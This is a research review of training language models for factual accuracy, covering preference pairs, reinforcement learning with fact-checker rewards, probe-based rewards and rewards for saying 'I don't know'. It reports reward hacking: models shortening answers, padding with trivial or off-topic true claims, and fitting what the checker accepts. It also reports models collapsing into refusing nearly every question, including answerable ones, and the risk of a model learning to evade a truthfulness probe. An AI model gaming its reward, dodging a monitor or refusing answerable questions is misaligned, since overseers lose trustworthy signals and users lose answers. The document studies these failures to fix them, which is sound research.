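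The training and the main test both used FActScore, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check answers from the older Llama 1. The share of claims these checkers found correct rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical answers. The improvement was real, although the automatic scores for biographies were seven to nine points higher than the human ones.

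Tian and colleagues tested their models narrowly, however. They trained the models to write biographies of well-known people and tested them on biographies of other well-known people, and did the same with common medical conditions. All the models had 7 billion parameters. The gains were also smaller when they started from Llama 2 Chat instead of the pretrained model. The share of correct claims rose from 75% to 83% for biographies, and only from 64% to 68% for medical questions.

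### From biographies to general requests

*FLAME* shows that preference training can leave a model with poor factual accuracy if the pairs are badly chosen. Lin and colleagues first trained a model to prefer answers written with retrieval over answers from memory. In the biography test, Wikipedia supported only 23.5% of that model's claims. The share was 41.6% when they took both answers from the model's memory and preferred the one with the higher FActScore.

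The pairs with retrieved text probably did so much harm because the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones mostly in details that the model didn't know. DPO made the model more likely to give such details, and without retrieval it had to invent them.

For general requests, Lin and colleagues therefore sampled all the answers from the fine-tuned model. They built one set of answer pairs to reward helpfulness. They built a second set, for factual requests only, by pairing the answer that had the largest share of correct claims with the answer that had the smallest, unless the two differed too much in helpfulness. The table compares versions of Llama 2 70B. Its last column shows how often a judge model preferred a version's answers to general requests over those of the version trained on human-written examples and helpfulness pairs.

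| Version | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Preferred on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model with five worked examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | Not tested |
| Human-written examples | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Human-written examples, then helpfulness pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% (baseline) |
| Human-written examples, then accuracy pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| *FLAME*, both stages | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |
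| Llama 2 Chat | 23.4 | 43.6 | 66.2% |

In *FLAME*, adding only accuracy pairs reduced errors but improved helpfulness less than adding helpfulness pairs did. With both kinds of pairs, the final model was about as helpful as the baseline and made 6.5 fewer false claims per biography. But more than half of its biographical claims were still false, and the pretrained model had a higher ratio of true to false claims, so *FLAME* reversed only part of the accuracy loss caused by ordinary fine-tuning.

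Later work applied the same idea to models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the researchers sampled ten answers per request, scored them with VeriScore, another claim-level checker, and kept about 3,700 pairs. They trained a model on these pairs with DPO as a baseline for online reinforcement learning, which scores new answers as the model changes.

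Most of this evidence about training on pairs of responses scored for accuracy comes from research models. Meta used DPO to train Llama 3, but for factuality training it describes the probing procedure and labelled data, not such pairs.

### What human raters reward

OpenAI used human preferences to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still invented facts, gave long hedged answers to simple questions and missed false premises.

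A rater who has the source text can see when a summary adds something, and many raters will recognise a popular misconception, but checking a stranger's biography takes much longer. Tian and colleagues, citing the FActScore paper, report that professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for each biography and charged about $2,000 for 505 of them. Raters comparing thousands of answers can't spend that long on each. They may well prefer a biography with exact dates to a vague one, even when the dates are invented, and training will then make invented dates more likely. Rewarding such confidence may also be one reason why GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

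Results for Llama 2 Chat show why this effect is hard to measure. In the *FLAME* tests, it made 43.6 false claims per biography, compared with 26.8 for the version trained only to imitate human-written examples. But in Tian and colleagues' tests, 75% of the smaller Llama 2 Chat's claims in biographies were right, slightly more than the 70% for their supervised version. Tian and colleagues asked only about well-known people, while the *FLAME* test included obscure ones, which may explain much of the difference. Llama 2 Chat's biographies also contained more claims in total in both tests, so a preference for detail, rather than for confidence, could have caused some of the errors. Training on helpfulness pairs judged by a model instead of human raters also increased false claims in *FLAME*, from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography.

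Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, correct such pairs instead of replacing them. They label each answer as factual or not, and swap the two before training if the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is factual. They also give extra weight to pairs in which only one answer is factual, and treat the others as ordinary DPO does.

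They tested the method on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights, and it reduced hallucination more than standard DPO did. For Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate by their own scoring was 42.4% without the training and 8.4% with it. The researchers deliberately added errors to some of the training pairs, and these may be easier to learn to avoid than the errors a model makes by itself. The method also needs a person or program to decide which answers are factual, so it moves the difficult checking from the raters to the labelling step.

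## Reinforcement learning with rewards for true statements

Preference training uses pairs of answers collected and compared in advance. As the model changes during training, it begins to make errors that those pairs don't contain. Reinforcement learning deals with this by scoring new answers from the current model throughout training. To reward factual accuracy, developers take the score from a checker that looks up the model's claims.

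### The training loop

Suppose the model is asked about the history of the Suez Canal. It writes several answers, which differ because the software picks each word partly at random. A second model splits each answer into claims, a search engine fetches pages about each claim, and a model decides whether the pages support it. The answer's score is the share of its claims that are supported.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same request. If four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, their average is 0.7. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely, with the largest changes for the scores furthest from the average. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from that request.

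Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so training maximises

score − β × distance from the original model

The distance measures how much training has changed the probabilities the model assigns to words. As in DPO, β controls how much these probabilities may change, and a small β lets the model find ways to score well without becoming more truthful.

### Why mathematics is easier to reward

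A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution almost instantly, and it is rarely wrong. Checking facts takes much longer. Meta's researchers used VeriScore, which checks an answer claim by claim, in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and it originally needed about two minutes per answer. They trained on about 4,000 requests with four answers each, and checking those 16,000 answers one at a time would have taken 22 days. They cut the time to under five seconds per answer by processing claims in parallel, but the checker then occupied 32 Nvidia H100 chips, as many as they used to update the model. Human fact-checkers charged about $4 per biography, and at that rate checking all 16,000 answers would have cost about $64,000.

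The checker also makes mistakes. The search may miss a page that supports a true claim, or the verifying model may misread the page. Random mistakes only add noise, but consistent ones do more harm. If the checker consistently overrates a style, training will make that style more common.

Having a language model judge the overall quality of each answer takes fewer resources, but errors have little effect on the scores such judges give. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give an example in which correcting a factual error raised an answer's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the judge's scores, the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

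Developers have mostly used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, and this may have made long factual answers worse. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that, across six tests, 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's claims were supported, compared with 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason before answering. Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 13 points lower than Qwen 2.5 32B, its counterpart without such training. The Meta researchers suspect that training on logical problems neglects facts, but other differences between the models could also explain the results.

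A model can also reach the right final answer through false steps, and a reward for the answer alone will reinforce those steps. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes adding a second reward based on how well each sentence of the reasoning is supported, averaged over all the sentences.

### How models game the score

Claim-level scores don't penalise omissions, so training on them gives the model an incentive to say less. An answer with eight true claims out of ten scores 0.8, while one with only four claims, all true, scores 1.0. The model can therefore raise its score by leaving out whatever it is unsure of, without learning any new facts.

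In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B at Baidu with truthfulness as the only factual reward. On LongWiki, a test of long answers based on Wikipedia, the share of correct claims rose from 43.5% to 72.4%. But recall, the share of expected facts that an answer supplies, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On a harder set of questions, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 15.3% of the time.

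A model can also raise its score by adding trivial true claims. If it adds ten of these to the answer with eight true claims out of ten, the score rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but both errors remain. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, warns of such padding. Its remedy is to group similar claims, count each group once, and give more weight to claims central to the answer.

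The padding can be off topic. When the Meta researchers asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and followed this with many correct facts about immigration law. Rewards for single reasoning steps also encourage padding. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave each sentence of the reasoning a reward of 1 if it was faithful to the supplied text and −1 if it wasn't. The model learned to write correct sentences that added no information, so the researchers penalized such sentences.

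Baichuan's report is evidence that at least one developer has used a factuality reward on its own model. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments on open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The low error rates OpenAI measured for GPT-5 can't show whether it was trained with such a reward, because a model that stored more knowledge or declined to answer more often would also make fewer errors.

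### Rewarding detail and relevance

The Meta researchers added two terms to the score:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. The logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before, so the model gains little from adding a fiftieth claim.

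With λ and μ both at zero, the answer with eight true claims out of ten scores 0.73 and the answer with four safe claims scores 0.80. Setting λ to 0.1 raises the scores to 0.95 and 0.96, nearly closing the gap. Setting μ to 0.1 instead puts the longer answer ahead, 0.83 to 0.80, if the judge prefers the longer answer, but not the shorter one, to the original model's answer.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights. The table gives averages over six tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

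| Terms in the reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
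| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone increased the number of supported claims, contrary to the simple prediction. The "+ 1" in the formula may partly explain this, since it gives an answer with one true claim a score of 0.5 and an answer with 50 true claims 0.98. But the judge rated the answers lower because some of their facts had little to do with the question. Adding the detail reward improved both measures of factual content but made the answers even less relevant.

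The relevance term solved most of this problem, and the researchers' main model uses it without any reward for detail. The same model trained with DPO on pairs scored for accuracy had almost the same share of supported claims (67.8%), but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. Compared with DPO, reinforcement learning improved helpfulness rather than accuracy, and some of that gain must come from the relevance term, because the DPO pairs were not scored for relevance.

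On biographies, more than half of the main model's claims still had no support. The final tests used the original version of VeriScore, the checker that the training reward was based on, and nobody checked the answers by hand. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning what VeriScore accepts rather than becoming more truthful.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen and colleagues removed partial credit. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward gives an answer 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved text and 0 if anything does, so a model can't offset an error by adding true claims.

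To save time, the researchers collected up to ten web pages for each training request in advance. During training, the software picks the eight most relevant passages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the whole answer in one step. Not splitting the answer into separate claims made training two to four times faster than with VeriScore. The checker looks only for contradictions, so it doesn't penalize claims that the pages don't mention, whether they are true or invented.

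The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B. The first column averages two tests of long answers. The second averages PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and the expert-level GPQA. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to general requests. The last column averages AlpacaEval and nine other tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten tests |
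|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% | 61.6% |
| DPO on accuracy pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| RL, share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% | 59.6% |
| RL, all-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% | 62.2% |

In long answers, the all-or-nothing reward reduced errors only slightly more than the reward for supported claims did. The two differed more clearly in helpfulness, as the reward for supported claims lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but almost all of the reduction was in incorrect claims, and the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

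Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of these skill tests fell by more than 10%. This partly explains the result on other skills, because a large loss was unlikely to appear in the final figures.

On short questions, the model mostly replaced wrong answers with "I don't know", which earns the full reward because it contradicts nothing. It declined 55.2% of the PopQA questions. When told to guess, it got 20.6% right, about the same as before training, so it hadn't lost knowledge. Other rewards for abstaining can make models decline too often. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describe models that came to decline nearly every question when wrong answers lost points.

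Chen and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing reward resists gaming, but in principle it favors short answers even more strongly. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, cutting an answer from 20 claims to five raises its chance of earning the reward from 36% to 77%. In one of their tests, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak. Tripling the penalty's weight, β, prevented this, so the reward works well only if that weight is well chosen.

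Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found that answers became much shorter with a stricter version, which gives no reward if any sentence lacks support, even if nothing contradicts it. The share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no unsupported sentences rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7. In a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6. Training also hurt performance on tasks in which facts hardly matter. A judge preferred Qwen3-4B's creative writing to another model's 20.8% of the time before training and 10.8% of the time afterward.

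### Checklists of what an answer should contain

An all-or-nothing score doesn't measure whether an answer left out the main point, so Wang and colleagues gave each training question a checklist. For a question about a treaty, the checklist might require the date, the parties and the main terms, and list the negotiators' names as optional. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a checklist, and a third model merged the two. An answer's checklist score depends mainly on the required points, and optional points count only if the answer covers all the required ones.

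Rewarding the checklist alone raised Qwen3-4B's coverage score from 45.9% to 54.6%, but the share of fully supported answers fell to 9.7%. The model had learned to mention everything on the list whether or not it could get the details right. The best compromise gave 50% of the weight to support, 40% to the checklist and 10% to a judge's preference. With this reward, 27.3% of answers were fully supported, the coverage score was 49.9%, and the judge preferred the model's creative writing 29.2% of the time. All three figures are better than the original model's, but the gain in support is less than a third of the gain from the strict reward.

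When the model wrote biographies from memory, the share of fully supported answers stayed near zero under every reward. Reinforcement learning on these questions doesn't teach the model facts it lacks, and a checklist may even lead it to make them up.

Li and colleagues address this by building each checklist from what the model can already say correctly. Their method, KLCF, first samples eight answers to each question from the pretrained model. Software extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become the checklist. The researchers also train a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true. During reinforcement learning, an answer earns credit for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for making claims that the small model rates as likely to be true.

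This moves all the searching to a preparation stage, which takes about 20 hours and produces results that developers can reuse. Computing the rewards then takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore.

The table shows results for a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The last column shows how often a judge preferred a trained version's LongFact answers to the starting model's.

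| Reward | FActScore (biographies) | Recall (LongWiki) | Preferred on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 50.3% | Baseline |
| FActScore | 57.6% | 47.2% | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 61.6% | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 55.7% | 66.3% | 79.3% |

Training on FActScore alone produced the most accurate biographies but the least popular answers. KLCF was two points less accurate but gave far more complete answers. Adding a reward for the number of claims achieved most of that gain in completeness without a checklist.

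KLCF rewards the model for facts it can already state, so it should avoid the harm that comes from training on unfamiliar ones, but it also can't teach the model anything new. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it could also reinforce mistakes in the pretrained model's knowledge, so they first check the claims against Wikipedia.

### Reading the reward from inside the model

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, carry some information about whether a claim is true. Developers can train a small program, called a probe, on labelled examples to read this information. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes instead of an outside checker to provide the reward.

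Researchers first had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer thousands of factual questions, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label the claims in its answers. They trained one probe to find claims in Gemma's text and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it and write a suitable passage. Two more probes graded the withdrawals and corrections, and these grades served as rewards in Gemma's training. An answer also had to be readable and on topic to earn the reward.

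Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini with web search instead would have cost at least $344,000. They needed Gemini to label the original examples, but not to check every new answer.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later errors less likely, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The 58% also depends on writing 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to choose the best. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article about the work, reports that inserting corrections made later text more accurate even with the untrained model, an effect of 24.9 points. Much of the improvement therefore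 comes from monitoring the model in use, and a developer who released only the trained weights would get only the 10% reduction.

That smaller gain did not come from saying less, since the model made 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before. Its scores on ten standard tests changed little, with the largest drop being two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the complete system, the probes caught 56% of the false claims, and the model properly corrected or withdrew 58% of those, which resolved about a third of all false claims. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any mistakes it makes consistently would affect both, although the researchers audited some of its labels by hand.

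The main risk is that the model learns to evade the detector. Training could change its activations so that the probe classifies a false claim as true. The developer could then no longer rely on the probe to reward or monitor the model. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations, because the probes weren't applied to them during training.

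After training, the reward probes identified good corrections equally reliably from the trained model's activations and the frozen copy's, which suggests that training had not disguised the model's activations. But using the frozen copy doesn't prevent the model from finding wording that the probes wrongly score as good. The researchers saw no sign of this in 360 training steps, but they acknowledge that longer training might produce it.

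## Training models to decline questions they cannot answer

Goodfire's probes estimate whether a claim is false after the model has written it. Activations can also help explain why a model answers a question instead of declining it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024.

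### A default that familiar names switch off

When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answered basketball. When they asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it declined. They found internal signals that represent being unable to answer and are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. A familiar name activates other signals that suppress these, and Haiku then answers, whereas an unfamiliar name leaves them active. To test whether the signals cause the behaviour, the researchers switched on the known-name signals while asking about Batkin, and Haiku then said fairly consistently that he played chess.

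This suggests how some hallucinations arise. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the model's default of declining to answer, but Haiku apparently couldn't recall which papers were his.

Raw activations are hard to interpret because each number takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers trained a substitute network that approximates Haiku's calculations with millions of features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. For each prompt, they drew a diagram of how the features affected one another, then tested it by strengthening or weakening features in Haiku itself. The diagrams gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left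 out part of the calculation. A few traced examples in one model also can't show how many hallucinations arise this way.

Pretraining favours answering even about unknown people, so the default of declining presumably comes from later training.

### Imitating "I don't know"

The simplest way to teach abstention is supervised fine-tuning on examples of it. Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *R-Tuning* (2024). In the version that later researchers use for comparison, the developer samples many answers to each training question, then trains the model to say "I don't know" if none is right and to give the correct answer otherwise. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question and trained the model to say "I don't know" only if all of them were wrong.

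Even with such strict labels, models trained to abstain can also decline questions they could answer. Wei and colleagues trained models on factual questions and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Before this training, the model got 83.0% right. After R-Tuning, it got 2.4% right and declined 91.3%. Gao and colleagues found the same effect with Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Its share of right answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3%, and it declined 87.8%.

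A likely reason is that the training examples give the same short reply to very different questions without explaining why it applies. Wei and colleagues also tried training the model on its own reasoning, keeping only reasoning that ended in the right answer or, for unknown questions, in "I don't know". This model still got 79.5% of the mathematics problems right and declined only 0.9%. But this training hardly taught Llama to decline, and errors on factual questions asked without retrieved passages rose from 53.1% to 56.8%.

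The share of relabelled examples matters too. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, compared two ways of preparing a small IBM model, Granite 2B, for reinforcement learning. One relabelled the questions the model got wrong as ones to decline, and the other did this to a random 30% of questions. After the same reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, the model prepared with random labels gave more right answers (35% compared with 21%) and fewer wrong ones (26% compared with 34%). Jha and colleagues attribute the other model's worse results to too many abstentions, since it was already declining about 60% of questions before reinforcement learning began.

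### A reward with three outcomes

Reinforcement learning can score abstention separately from a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and "I don't know" earns r, a number between the two. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Answering pays better than abstaining when 2p − 1 is greater than r, which means

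p > (1 + r)/2

This is the confidence threshold t in another form. With r = 0, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Lowering r to −0.5 moves the threshold to 25%, and raising it to 0.5 moves it to 75%.

A model in GRPO training might respond to the same question eight times, answering correctly twice, abstaining three times and answering incorrectly three times.

| Sampled answers | Right-or-wrong reward | Compared with the average of −0.5 | Three-way reward, r = 0 | Compared with the average of −0.125 |
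|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right | 1 | +1.5 | 1 | +1.125 |
| 3 abstentions | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 |
| 3 wrong | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.875 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward makes abstentions and errors less likely by the same amount, while the three-way reward makes abstentions more likely because they score slightly above the group's average. GRPO then divides each score's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation, which gives 1.44 for right answers, 0.16 for abstentions and −1.12 for wrong ones.

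With r = 0, the group's average is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by eight. Abstentions therefore score above the average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. If one of the three wrong answers had been right, the average would have been +0.125 and training would have discouraged abstaining. The example above encourages abstention, although Wei and colleagues describe any group that mixes abstentions with at least one right answer as discouraging it.

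### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues, mostly at Meta and the University of Virginia, used this reward with r = 0 to train two small models on questions from CRAG, a factual question set. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages over all four for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | No passages: right | No passages: wrong | No passages: abstained | Passages: right | Passages: wrong | Passages: abstained |
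|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL cut errors by more than half in both settings. When the model had retrieved passages, it also gave more right answers than before training, but this gain can't be attributed to abstention, because the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy further. Compared with that reward, TruthRL lowered the share of right answers by 7.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9. The other model, Qwen2.5 7B, became slightly less accurate after training, going from 22.7% to 18.6% without passages and from 38.6% to 37.6% with them.

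TruthRL mostly declined questions it could not answer. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it declined 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the right-or-wrong version was wrong nearly every time. Abstention also carried over to the school mathematics problems much less than it did with R-Tuning. The model got 84.6% of them right and declined 2.7%.

Gao and colleagues used the same reward with different training questions and found more over-abstention. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, Llama's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%, and the model declined 28.1% of the questions.

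### Raising and lowering the reward for abstaining

Jha and colleagues varied r on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option and trained Granite 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. Before training, with the fifth option available, Granite got 44.8% right and 48.6% wrong, and Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong.

| r | Threshold | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
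|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

With r = −0.5, the results closely follow the formula. The threshold is 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options, so abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and neither model abstained. At the other end of the range of r, Granite declined every question. Qwen with r = 0.3 made far fewer errors than before training, but its accuracy fell by 17 points. With r = 0, its accuracy fell by almost 10 points and it made practically as many errors as before. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

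Wei and colleagues tried three values of r, the reward for abstaining, on CRAG with retrieved passages. As r rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, errors fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. They conclude that 0 is the best choice, but their main score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, also gives an abstention 0 points. If an abstention earns half a point instead, the model trained with r = 0.5 scores about 52 and the one trained with r = 0 scores about 49. The right value of r depends on how much harm an error does, which experiments on accuracy cannot determine.

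Changing r also has no effect if the model never abstains. On competition mathematics, Granite declined 0.03% of problems before training and none after training with r = −0.25. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that appears in the model's sampled answers, and almost none of these were abstentions. Jha and colleagues got abstentions on this test only by first fine-tuning the model on "I don't know" examples.

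### Fitting the reward to the question

A fixed r applies equally to easy questions and ones the model cannot answer. Wei and colleagues tried labelling the unanswerable questions before training and rewarding abstention only on those, but this worked slightly worse than the plain three-way reward. They suggest the labels go out of date as the model changes.

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, uses the current group of sampled answers instead. Errors always score −1, while abstentions score −1 if any answer in the group is right and 1 if none is. A preliminary stage builds accuracy by scoring answers to half of the training questions with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. When Gao and colleagues used that reward for the whole preliminary stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again.

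The table compares the methods on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
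| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL gives more right answers than TruthRL but also more wrong ones. Its score, right answers minus wrong ones, is slightly higher than TruthRL's with Llama (26.0 to 23.4) and lower with Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). The extra errors follow from KARL's rule, which discourages a model from abstaining on a question if it gets at least one of eight attempts right. A model with only a 10% chance of answering correctly will do that 57% of the time.

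Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the proportion of right answers rather than the presence of one. Their method takes TruthRL's scores and adds

1 − 2 × (right answers ÷ all attempted answers)

to the score of each abstention. In the group of eight above, two of the five attempts were right, so each abstention gains 0.2 and its score rises from 0.16 to 0.36. If four of the five had been right, each abstention would have lost 0.6. Pan and colleagues add this after GRPO has compared the answers. When they changed the reward itself, a higher reward for abstaining raised the group's average, which weakened the encouragement for rare right answers to hard questions, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

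Pan and colleagues tested TIAR on *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, missing details, false premises or outdated facts. The main score, F1, combines the share of questions needing abstention that the model declined with the share of its abstentions that were justified. With Llama, TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 test sets and had nearly the same accuracy (72.6% compared with 72.7%). The gains were small. The largest among six featured sets was 2.1 points, and the underlying percentages are consistent with a difference of one question. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance could explain much of the result.

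Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained models that search Wikipedia repeatedly before answering. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the model does better by answering when its chance of being right exceeds the reward for abstaining. Their method, AWA-RL, sets that reward at roughly 1 − p^γ, where p is how often an earlier version of the model got the question right and γ is what the researchers call the courage factor. The model needs a 50% chance of being right to break even when γ = 1, but only about 25% when γ = 0.2. AWA-RL also lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the model abstains less often.

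The table gives averages over three sets of multi-hop questions for Qwen2.5 7B, which had first learned to imitate a stronger model's searches.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 for every question | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| 0.8 for every question | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Adapted to the question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

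The model trained with the adapted reward made about as many errors as the one trained with the fixed reward of 0.2, but it answered four more questions per hundred correctly. This is a useful gain, though the method needs an extra run through all the training questions to estimate p.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model without first using imitation learning to teach it to search. With a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining, the model declined 99.9% of questions and got none right.

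### Collapse into abstaining on everything

A reward of 0.05 can have such a large effect because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention scores 2.65 after the division, whether its reward was 0.05 or 0.5. Many groups look like this early in training. Gao and colleagues counted the groups that could influence abstention and found that those with only wrong answers and abstentions dominated. Each such group makes abstaining more likely, so the model starts to decline before it has learned to answer.

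Llama soon declined every question when trained with TruthRL's reward on small batches of 64. All the answers in a group then had the same score, so the reward provided no further training signal.

Developers might expect the usual penalty for drifting from the original model to pull it back, since the original answered most questions. Che and colleagues show why this fails. Let a be the probability that the model answers and v the logarithm of its odds of answering, a/(1 − a). The training push on v is

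a(1 − a) × [gain − β × (v − v₀)]

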